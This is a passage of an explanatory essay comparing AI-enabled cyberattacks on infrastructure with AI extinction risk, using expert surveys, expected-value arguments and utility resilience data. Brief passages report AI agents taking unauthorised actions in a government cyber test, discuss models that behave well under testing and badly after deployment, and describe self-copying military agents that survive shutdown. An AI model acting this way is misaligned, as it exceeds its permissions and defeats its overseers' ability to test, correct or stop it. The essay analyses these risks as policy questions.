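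*SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes the same difficulty. Operators have old machines that they can rarely stop or test, and they depend on products whose inner workings they cannot inspect. Much research on AI security assumes easier conditions. Adding AI to the control room could also create a new weakness. If someone tampers with the information an AI assistant uses, it might recommend an unsafe action to an operator who is too tired or hurried to question it.

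Defenders of infrastructure may also adopt AI later than attackers. SaferAI expects small infrastructure companies to be slower to use the latest models. Several people in Halstead and Righetti's survey doubted that giving defenders a new model four months early would be enough. Four months is the low end of AISI's estimate that closed models are four to seven months ahead of open-weight ones.

The calculation exaggerates the attackers' advantage in some respects. Operators can often protect a faulty device without repairing it by disconnecting it from the internet or separating it from the office network. They may also be able to run the equipment by hand. An attacker who has found a fault in a controller still needs to understand what that controller does at a particular plant.

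Andrew Lohn, a cybersecurity researcher, reviewed arguments on both sides in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) and concluded that the subject has too many parts for a single answer, because AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others. The security engineer Eric Rescorla, who writes as ekr, says in a working draft from July 2026 that the situation currently favours attackers and may do so for some time. This is compatible with Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, which allows for a period of attacker advantage. There are good reasons to expect that period to end for software that its makers can update quickly, but for old industrial equipment it could last until the owners replace it.

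### What 272 experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares cyberattacks with other dangers from AI, including misalignment, in which systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. The studies discussed so far compare cyberattacks only with other cyberattacks. The researchers surveyed 272 experts from many countries in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers.

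The experts assessed 24 risks, each rating the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100% probability among five levels of harm that it could cause between late 2025 and late 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage of another kind. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten kinds of harm that the experts could consider, including damage to infrastructure, democracy and privacy. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* reports that the collapse of a continent's infrastructure also counted as catastrophic. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which cost £1.9 billion, would fall one level lower.

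The experts gave AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies continued as they were. They gave misalignment about 17%. The confidence interval shows how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. The true chance could still lie outside it, since all the experts could be wrong in the same direction.

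The experts then estimated the risks again, assuming that governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. Their estimates fell to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and 9% for misalignment, a drop of a little under half in each case. The researchers did not specify the precautions, so different experts may have had very different policies in mind.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, which is remarkably high. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were unrelated. With a chance of exactly 10% for each of the 18 risks, that would make the chance of at least one catastrophe 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. They did not ask the experts for this combined chance, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated, meaning that some would tend to happen together. They describe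 the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, and do not claim that events will happen at these rates.

The Delphi figures may be too high, judging by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The median expert on that panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031 if it happened at all. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21% to weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though their threshold was a million deaths and their deadline was slightly earlier. Part of the gap may come from harms that only the Delphi study counted, such as the collapse of democracy. The format may also have mattered, because people who must spread 100% over five levels may put more on the top one than they would if asked about it separately.

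The experts in the Delphi study also rated information, finance and national security as the parts of the economy most vulnerable to AI risks. They gave lower ratings to agriculture and manufacturing, where companies use less AI. These ratings are a poor guide to the risk of cyberattacks on supplies, because an attacker with an AI model can stop production at a brewery or car factory that uses no AI.

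### Why 21% and 17% do not rank infrastructure attacks against extinction

The study's "weapons and cyberattacks" category combines attacks on power grids with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, so its results don't show that experts worry more about cyberattacks than about losing control of AI. For example, one expert might see an 18% chance of a $100 billion cyberattack and a 3% chance of a biological attack that kills a million people, while another sees the reverse. Ignoring the small chance of both happening, each would answer 21% for the category, although only the first has a strong reason to put infrastructure ahead of pandemics.

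The categories also overlap. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with "dangerous capabilities", which include the ability to carry out cyberattacks. A disaster caused by a misaligned AI attacking a power grid could fit at least two categories.

Another problem is that the threshold for catastrophe groups very different harms together. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count the same as an epidemic that killed a million people, or as human extinction. A million deaths would be only about 0.012% of the world's population. The experts may have been thinking mostly of financial losses when they considered cyberattacks and of something much worse when they considered misalignment, or the reverse, and readers can't tell which from the percentages alone. Saeri and colleagues accept that the harms they placed at the same level may not be equally bad.

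Estimates also depend on the deadline. Companies can suffer a cyberattack at any time, but many accounts of how AI could cause extinction require systems more capable than those of 2025. An expert who thought such systems would arrive in the 2030s could give misalignment a low estimate for 2030 and still consider it the greatest danger of the century.

### Forecasts of mass death and extinction

Surveys with higher thresholds give much lower figures. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked specialists and superforecasters to estimate the chances of several global disasters and try to persuade one another. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction this century was roughly 3%, which is the figure Saeri and colleagues cite. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%.

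In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, asked its panel about a disaster in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. More than 800 million people would die in such a disaster, but over seven billion could survive.

| Survey and respondents | Date asked | What counts | Deadline | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
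| Forecasting Research Institute: AI experts / superforecasters / public | May–June 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100bn in damage | 2050 | 62% / 70% / 35% |
| Saeri and colleagues: AI experts | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100bn in losses or comparable harm from AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks | 2030 | 21%, or 12% with precautions |
| Saeri and colleagues: AI experts | Late 2025 | The same level of harm from misalignment | 2030 | About 17%, or 9% with precautions |
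| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: specialists and superforecasters | 2022 | About 800 million deaths from AI | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AI experts | May–June 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies because of AI | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% if AI progress is slow; 1% / 5% / 10% if it is rapid |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: AI specialists / superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | About 3% / 0.4% |

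The rows differ in more than the number of deaths. The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and its respondents could not have known how fast AI would improve. The 10% figure for 2100 is conditional on rapid progress, while the tournament's 3% covers every pace of progress. Subtracting one row from another therefore does not give, for example, the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity but leaves survivors.

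The table gives some idea of how the threshold affects the answer. For 2030, estimates of the probability of a catastrophe in the Delphi sense are between 9% and 21%, while all the estimates for hundreds of millions of deaths are 1% or less. Most of the harm that experts expect in the next few years is therefore the kind humanity would survive. Estimates for the worst outcomes by the end of the century are higher and much less certain.

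The smallest disasters in the table are those that kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents how an AI-driven event might do this, the most common answers were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Such errors could happen without an attacker, for example if an AI system that runs part of a power grid makes a mistake. The published summary does not give the share of larger disasters that would begin in either way, so readers cannot use it to estimate the risk that an infrastructure attack kills a tenth of humanity.

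The panel also compared AI with other causes of mass death. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if it progressed rapidly, and about 30% if it progressed slowly. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming a factor in nearly every kind of disaster, including wars and pandemics that people might otherwise blame on something else. Others thought pandemics and wars remained serious dangers without AI. Some also doubted that an AI disaster would ever kill so many people, because they expected governments to impose protective rules after smaller disasters.

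## Arguments for putting extinction first, and the objections

Expert surveys estimate how likely a disaster is. A government deciding what to fund also needs to know how much would be lost and how much its money could reduce the risk. People who would put extinction first argue mainly from the size of the loss, which they say includes all future generations. Their critics doubt that the loss is so large, or that anyone knows how to make extinction less likely.

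### The difference between losing 99% and losing everyone

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the argument its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He believed the difference between the wars was "very much greater", because only the second ends human history. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began about 6,000 years ago.

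Parfit expected two very different groups to see extinction as a great loss. Utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would count the lost happiness of everyone who might otherwise have lived. People who care more about what humanity achieves in science, the arts and the pursuit of a just society would regret extinction because the greatest achievements probably lie ahead.

The comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war recover. If they never did, both wars would destroy most of the future, and the gap between them would be much smaller. Likewise, Parfit's view gives reason to rank a long worldwide blackout far below extinction only if civilisation is likely to recover from it.

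The philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years. At 100 years each, that makes 10<sup>16</sup> lives, or ten million billion. Reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives:

10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>

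Toby Ord, another philosopher, argues from larger probabilities. *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and the chance of one from AI alone at about one in ten. It also gives reasons that involve no arithmetic, such as a duty to the earlier generations who built what people have now.

### Probability, loss and the share of risk removed

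A simple rule combines the three quantities that a funder needs:

expected lives saved = probability × lives lost × share of the risk removed

In an invented example, a government can spend the same sum on protecting infrastructure or on preventing extinction.

| | Infrastructure attack | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 10% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it does | 10,000 | 8 billion |
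| Expected deaths | 1,000 | 8 million |
| Share of the risk that the money removes | Half | One millionth |
| Expected lives saved | 500 | 8 |

In the example, extinction causes 8,000 times as many expected deaths as attacks on infrastructure, but the government saves over 60 times as many lives by spending the money on infrastructure as it would by spending it on reducing extinction risk. Engineers know how to install a backup pump, but hardly anyone knows how to remove a given share of the extinction risk, so work on extinction is assumed to have a tiny effect.

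The answer reverses if the money removes more than one part in 16,000 of the extinction risk, because it then saves more than 500 lives. If it removes one part in 1,000, it saves 8,000.

Counting future people can also reverse the answer. If the money still removes only a millionth of the risk, extinction work saves more lives when the loss exceeds 500 billion lives. With Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives, it saves an expected 10 million. Two officials could therefore agree on the probability of each disaster and still fund different work, because one of them counts future generations or has more confidence in the research.

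### Probabilities that nobody can check

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. An insurer can set car premiums by counting past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. The effects of policies are also uncertain, and a measure meant to reduce the risk might increase it.

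Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The figure described their uncertainty, since the asteroid was either on a collision course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think the true risk of catastrophic misalignment may likewise be zero, and that research could help show whether it is.

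In the invented example, suppose estimates of the extinction risk run from 0.01% to 10%, and estimates of the share of that risk the money would remove run from one millionth to one thousandth. The expected number of lives saved is then anywhere from 0.8 to 800,000. Infrastructure work saves 500, which is within that range, so the calculation can't rank the two options.

The problem gets worse when the future could contain very many lives. A project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives has an expected value of 10,000 lives, so this rule ranks it above saving 500 people for certain. But nobody could tell whether the true chance was one in a trillion or zero, or whether the project slightly raised the risk. Philosophers call following expected value even in such cases "fanaticism".

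Defenders of the calculation can reasonably reply that poor evidence about a risk is no reason to treat it as zero, and that a government that spends nothing on the problem in effect does that. Estimates for the largest infrastructure attacks are also weak, since nobody has seen a cyberattack cause a $100 billion blackout. And experts put the chance of mass death from AI this century at a few per cent, far above one in a trillion.

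These replies concern the probability of disaster, but they help much less in estimating how much of the risk money can remove, which none of those surveys measured. A person could accept Ord's one-in-ten estimate and still not know whether a particular research grant would lower the risk by a thousandth or not at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection is stronger against licensing or banning AI models than against funding safety research, which restricts nobody.

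### How much future there is to lose

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count and that a larger total of good lives is better. He argues that the usual calculations still greatly overstate what prevention achieves.

Bostrom's calculation treats a small reduction in risk as a chance of securing the whole billion years. But people today can mostly affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, and later generations will face their own dangers. For humanity to have a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million in every century. Ord's estimate for this century is almost 100,000 times higher.

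If the risk is the same in every century, a short formula gives the number of further centuries that humanity can expect to complete. With *r* as the risk per century, it is:

(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect four more centuries, and at 1%, 99. If people removed all of this century's risk but later centuries stayed as dangerous as before, the expected number would rise from four to five at the higher risk and from 99 to 100 at the lower. The gain is one century either way, which is valuable but tiny compared with a billion years.

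The future population may also be much smaller than Bostrom assumed. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from over five in 1965, and most rich countries have been below the replacement level for decades. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66. In that case, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

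The result of the invented example depends heavily on these figures. As before, the money could either remove one millionth of a 0.1% extinction risk or save 500 lives by protecting infrastructure. Each total includes the 8 billion people alive today.

| Assumption about the future | Future lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Future people do not count | None | 8 |
| Bostrom's population, 20% risk per century | 4 billion | 12 |
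| Birth rates settle at a low level | 30 billion | 38 |
| Bostrom's population, 1% risk per century | About 100 billion | About 110 |
| Bostrom's population, 0.1% risk per century | About 1 trillion | About 1,000 |
| Bostrom's population, no further risk for a billion years | 10 million billion | 10 million |

Extinction work does better only in the last two rows. Surviving this century is therefore worth less if the risk is high in every century, which is a problem for anyone who uses a high estimate to argue for urgency.

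Thorstad tests the point on a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. One version of the estimate put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the overall extinction risk is 20% per century and the benefit is limited to this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best health charities can save a year of life for about $100. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so the programme might still be worth buying for some of them, but it would no longer be thousands of times better than everything else.

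Supporters of the extinction-first view can reply that the risk won't stay constant. Ord thinks humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that could soon give way to permanent safety. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in a million in every later one. Removing this century's risk would then add about 200,000 expected centuries, instead of the one it would add if the risk stayed constant. This restores nearly all of the far future's weight, but only if somebody can explain why the technologies of later centuries will be so much safer than those of this one. Hope that wiser institutions or well-behaved AI will make them safer isn't evidence that this will happen.

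Population forecasts over several centuries are not firm evidence either. Groups with high birth rates might grow, or technology might make it easier to raise children. Thorstad finds both unlikely to reverse the trend but accepts that the projections could be wrong.

Some philosophers see no loss in happy people never being born, so they would count only the harm of extinction to the 8 billion people alive today. Parfit rejected that conclusion but admitted in the same book that he had found no satisfactory theory of how to count future people.

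If the population shrinks, wars and famines matter more relative to extinction. Thorstad reports an argument that these shocks, if they happen in the coming decades, could change the number of future lives by a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. A famine after a long loss of electricity would then matter far more, relative to extinction, than it does in Parfit's comparison of two wars.

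### The case for strengthening society instead

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think governments have to settle these disputes before acting. They recommend resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is safer from criminals, hostile states and software faults. It would also be safer from an AI that acted against its makers' wishes, if the AI attacked through the same computers. Governments can fund such measures without knowing the exact probability of each risk.

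This is a strong argument for protecting infrastructure, but manual pumps do nothing against a new disease, which RAND's study did not rule out as a route to extinction. Reducing that risk requires other defences.

Resilience can also conflict with controlling a very powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making AI widely available for defence, including through open-weight models, because a few dominant systems would give everyone the same weaknesses. They acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, harder to control. They would go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a change might come too late.

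Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence rests largely on how organisations adopt technology. They argue that an AI sent to buy paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. But owners would not catch an AI that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can detect it by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI systems. Testing is not always safe either, since AI agents took unauthorised actions during AISI's cyber test.

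*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a broader objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. A sudden change could still follow a slow start.

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's effects on jobs would be slow, but thought its unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary government action. They replied in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, conceding that AI might again give attackers the advantage and that power grids, hospitals and schools were at real risk. They still opposed relying on restrictions, because open-weight models follow the best closed ones within months.

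Their historical example is the spread of internet worms, which for a time let teenagers take down major websites. Society responded with better browsers, automatic testing, faster fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. The example fits office software better than a waterworks, where flaws take much longer to fix.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why governments have done so little of what they recommend. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies and companies, while a president can restrict a handful of AI developers much more easily. This weakens their case, because resilience measures can't save lives if governments don't carry them out. In the invented example, infrastructure work saved 500 lives. If there were only a 20% chance that the government would complete it, the expected number of lives saved would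 be 100.

### When smaller harms add up

Protecting infrastructure might also make extinction less likely, which the table of 500 against 8 leaves out. If the infrastructure money removed even one ten-thousandth of the extinction risk, it would save another 800 expected lives, more than it saves directly. Several writers think the two risks are connected, but they disagree about how.

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, which Ord and Bostrom mostly have in mind, a very powerful AI causes a sudden and final disaster. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller harms from AI weaken institutions, markets and public trust over the years, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

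Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. False images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

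The blackout in this story could be much the same as one that a healthier society would survive. The danger of an infrastructure attack therefore depends partly on the condition of the society it hits, which a count of direct deaths would miss.

The story is much better at explaining how the collapse spreads than why it would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is far more connected. COVID-19 began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the world recovered from most of that disruption, partly because the same connections carried vaccines, money and information. The paper cites Buldyrev and colleagues' network model of cascading failures, which does not include repairs.

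Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair the damage. Suppose a society's ability to recover starts at 100 points and each shock removes 10. If people rebuild all 10 before the next shock, the losses never accumulate, but if they rebuild only eight, the society's ability to recover reaches zero in fewer than 50 shocks. Past cyberattacks provide some evidence of repair, since customers of companies hit by NotPetya tended to find new suppliers. Nobody has measured whether trust in governments or the news also recovers.

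Kasirzadeh accepts that the interactions are hard to predict, and recommends monitoring many parts of society for signs that a dangerous threshold is near. This is sensible, although no one yet knows where the thresholds are. Narayanan and Kapoor share the concern about gradual harm but think it is unlikely to be existential. They worry less about cyberattackers than about companies and governments using AI for ordinary purposes, such as cutting wages or watching citizens.

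### Military AI that spreads by itself

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) warn about AI agents that armed forces might build to plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction. They claim such agents could cause a catastrophe, not extinction. Their definition of catastrophe covers unlikely events with enormous losses, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end.

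Their argument begins with why states might want such agents. A government could use them to coerce an enemy by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership. Rivals who fear falling behind could deploy the agents before testing them properly.

A software agent that could copy itself would survive its owners shutting down one computer, and it would not run out of fuel or ammunition as an escaped robot tank soon would. Dubber and Lazar think defenders might never be sure they had removed every copy, and that complete removal could require rebuilding parts of the world's telecommunications. As a precedent, they cite the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which could not plan or adapt but, by their estimate, did over $14 billion in damage in 2017.

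In mid-2025 they knew of no public evidence that any state had used a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and they considered independent decision-making the least developed part. AI models have since completed long simulated attacks alone, which narrows that gap. It is now more doubtful that an agent able to survive on many computers could also keep essential services off. NotPetya mostly stopped office work, and an escaped agent would still face unfamiliar equipment and staff who could switch to manual operation.

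Dubber and Lazar also criticise the usual arguments about extinction. They say these arguments show that an AI could conceivably destroy humanity but not how, and so give officials little guidance. Officials might even conclude that they can wait for clearer evidence. Chin (2025) makes the same criticism in almost the same words in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, so the two papers hardly count as independent support. Chin proposes mapping each risk step by step, from a model's abilities to the final harm, so that people can see where to intervene.

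The complaint about vagueness is justified for some of the older literature, but less so for work such as RAND's study, which examined particular routes to extinction. A general claim can also be more likely to be true than a detailed one. If a scenario needs five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 3% chance. The general claim that people might lose control of AI covers that scenario and many others. A detailed scenario helps engineers decide what to build, but it can make one route seem more likely than it is.

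In their 2025 abstract for the NeurIPS conference, Dubber and Lazar drop the criticism of AI safety researchers and say only that debates about military AI have neglected the danger. This narrower claim is easier to defend because those debates have focused on weapons that kill people directly, such as armed drones.

### From a blackout to a war

Whether a cyberattack starts a war may depend on whether the victim blames the right country. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a government could retaliate against a country that had nothing to do with the attack. Automated retaliation could make this worse. In 2014, a leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing a system to block cyberattacks automatically, and that a later version might strike back without human involvement.

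If several countries had such systems, a false alarm could set off a series of attacks before anyone could intervene. Something similar happened in finance in 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and wiped a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. The market soon recovered, but deaths in a war could not be reversed.

Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported incoming American missiles. Petrov judged the report a false alarm and did not pass it on, whereas a machine that followed the rules would have.

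Even if escalation is unlikely, its expected harm can exceed the direct harm of an attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major attack on a power grid, a 10% chance that the attack starts a war between nuclear powers, and a 10% chance that the war turns nuclear and kills a billion people. The combined chance is 0.1%, which gives a million expected deaths, 1,000 times as many as the infrastructure attack in the earlier example. But this estimate depends heavily on the two chances of escalation, which are guesses about how leaders would behave. If both are 1% instead of 10%, the estimate falls to 10,000 expected deaths.

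Past attacks are only limited evidence for those guesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a damaging attack on infrastructure as an act of war that brings a full military response. Yet the power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016 brought no such response, and the United States answered NotPetya with sanctions and criminal charges. These cases suggest that governments are more restrained than the argument assumes. However, none of them killed large numbers of people, and Ukraine was already fighting Russian-backed forces. The attacks on American water systems in 2026 also came during an existing war.

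Competition could make leaders less cautious. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a leader who expects a 99% chance of losing a war might accept a 10% chance of human extinction to avoid defeat. The figures are invented, but during the Cold War both sides kept building weapons they feared could destroy them. Even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, according to RAND, so competition could more plausibly lead to a global catastrophe than to extinction. A billion deaths would still be reason enough for a government to take this risk seriously when choosing what to fund.

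### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the extinction-first view often say that it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent problems first. The complaint includes a testable claim that people who hear about extinction care less about everything else.

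*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose their hypotheses after seeing the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various AI risks concerned them.

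Participants worried much more about immediate harms, such as bias in AI systems, than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms. The large sample and random assignment of headlines make this good evidence against the simplest form of the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms.

It is weaker evidence about spending. A person can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another, but a ministry that moves part of a fixed budget from infrastructure to extinction research has less to spend on infrastructure, even if its officials care about it as much as before. The participants were also members of the public who had just read some headlines, whereas the ministers, foundations and editors who decide where money and attention go may have heard the same arguments from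 colleagues and lobbyists for years.

Total funding can also change. Britain founded the institute now called AISI in November 2023, six months after the public statement on extinction risk. The institute's cyber tests now provide some of the best evidence about attacks on industrial systems, so concern about extreme risks may have led to funding for work that also helps protect infrastructure. Researchers would need to compare grants, staff and parliamentary time before and after such warnings to find out whether this is typical.

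## What governments, utilities and AI companies are doing, and which risk it reduces

Laws, budgets and company rules are good evidence of people's priorities, because each one takes someone's money or restricts what they can do. Infrastructure law mostly requires companies to prevent and report disruption. The newer rules on advanced AI cover larger harms, but their thresholds are still far below human extinction.

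### Keeping a plant running without its computers

The cheapest protection for many small utilities is to disconnect their industrial controllers from the internet, as CISA urged water systems to do in July. The drawback is that an engineer who used to adjust a pump from home must now drive to it.

Operators can also separate the plant's network from the office network, so an infection in the billing department does not reach the pumps. This would not have helped Asahi much, so a factory also needs a way to sell and ship its goods when its office computers fail.

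Spare parts and stock shorten stoppages. A water company with a spare controller can replace a damaged one in hours instead of waiting weeks for delivery. However, a spare from the same maker may have the same fault as the original.

If the control system fails completely, staff can run the process by hand, as Ukrainian crews did in 2015. They need valves and switches that a person can move, written procedures, and enough trained people for every shift. A plant that two people can run from a screen may need ten if someone has to stand at each pump. Most companies could probably find enough people for an afternoon, but would find it much harder to keep the plant staffed that way for a week.

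### How many plants could last two days

The SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, surveys industrial companies every year. Christopher (2026) presented the latest results in November, in *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*. Only 15% of respondents said their critical processes could fully sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours, according to Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. Another 34% said they partly could, and 40% did not know.

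If the survey's 696 respondents were a random sample and all answered the question, the margin of error on the 15% would be under three percentage points. Self-selection is a larger source of doubt, because people who answer a security survey may differ from those who don't. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*), and several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

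Other surveys give higher figures. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a written and rehearsed plan for operating in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. SANS also reported that 61% of facilities in a separate water-sector survey had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually. These results need not conflict with the 15%, because a utility can pass a two-hour test and still be unable to operate manually for three days.

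Two days may also be too short. In the 2026 survey, 31% of ransomware incidents left a facility or system down for eight to 30 days, and 11% for one to three months. A plant that could run by hand for only 48 hours would therefore run out of time in at least 42% of such incidents, if the affected system was essential.

SANS also asked a smaller group of senior executives what would happen if attackers completely compromised their office IT. All who answered expected production to continue, 38% of them indefinitely and 62% for a time on manual controls. These answers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because losing office IT is less serious for a plant than losing its central control system. Only 14% of these executives reported routine technical tests, so there was little evidence to support their confidence.

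Plant managers and front-line operators, who would have to run the equipment, must attend incident exercises at 58% of the executives' organisations, compared with 83% for office security staff.

Practising recovery may help organisations restore service faster. Among those that test their plans at least once a year and have fully included industrial systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most important facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. Only 16% have fully included those systems, so this group can contain at most about 111 of the 696 respondents. The gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, but well-funded companies may be more likely both to test and to recover quickly. The figures are also expectations, and Hinton cites separate research by the company Cohesity, which found that real recoveries take about twice as long as planned.

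The survey also found that respondents depend on suppliers and key employees in ways that spare parts would not fix. Of those surveyed, 58% said they would shut down or be unable to operate within a year if their main automation supplier disappeared. Replacing the supplier would take 42% of respondents one to three years, and 28% three to five. Losing one or two key employees would also be a problem, and 68% said it would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk.

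*OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that about a third of the organisations are using AI or other automation to make up for staff shortages. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published with Australian and other partners, advises operators to understand the risks before they connect AI to a physical process and to keep people responsible for safety. An operator that relies on AI to fill a vacancy may have nobody left who can run the plant by hand.

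Markovic (2026) reports in *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* that only 18% of industrial organisations were very confident they could detect AI threats.

### The American water rule that did not survive

The United States has mandatory cybersecurity standards for the large power stations and transmission lines in its main electricity grid, but nothing as strict for water. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the agency had exceeded its powers and would impose costs that small suppliers could not afford.

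A federal appeals court suspended the rule in July 2023, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The next month, CyberAv3ngers attacked the water authority in Aliquippa. The rule might not have prevented that attack, since states inspect most community water systems only about once every three years, but it would have required inspectors to look for exposed controllers.

A 2018 US law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and to prepare an emergency plan. This covers most customers but leaves out most systems, because tens of thousands of them are very small. The law lets utilities write their own assessments, and the EPA said in 2024 that over 70% of the utilities it had recently inspected did not fully comply.

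The federal government has reduced the staff who advise utilities. CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025, and the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's roughly $3 billion budget by nearly $500 million for the following year. CISA also stopped funding a free service that warned state and local governments about attacks. The administration said that CISA had strayed from its main work and that states should take more responsibility for their own preparedness. Large states may be able to do so, but a village waterworks that lost free federal advice has not gained a security engineer to replace it.

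### Project Watershed 250

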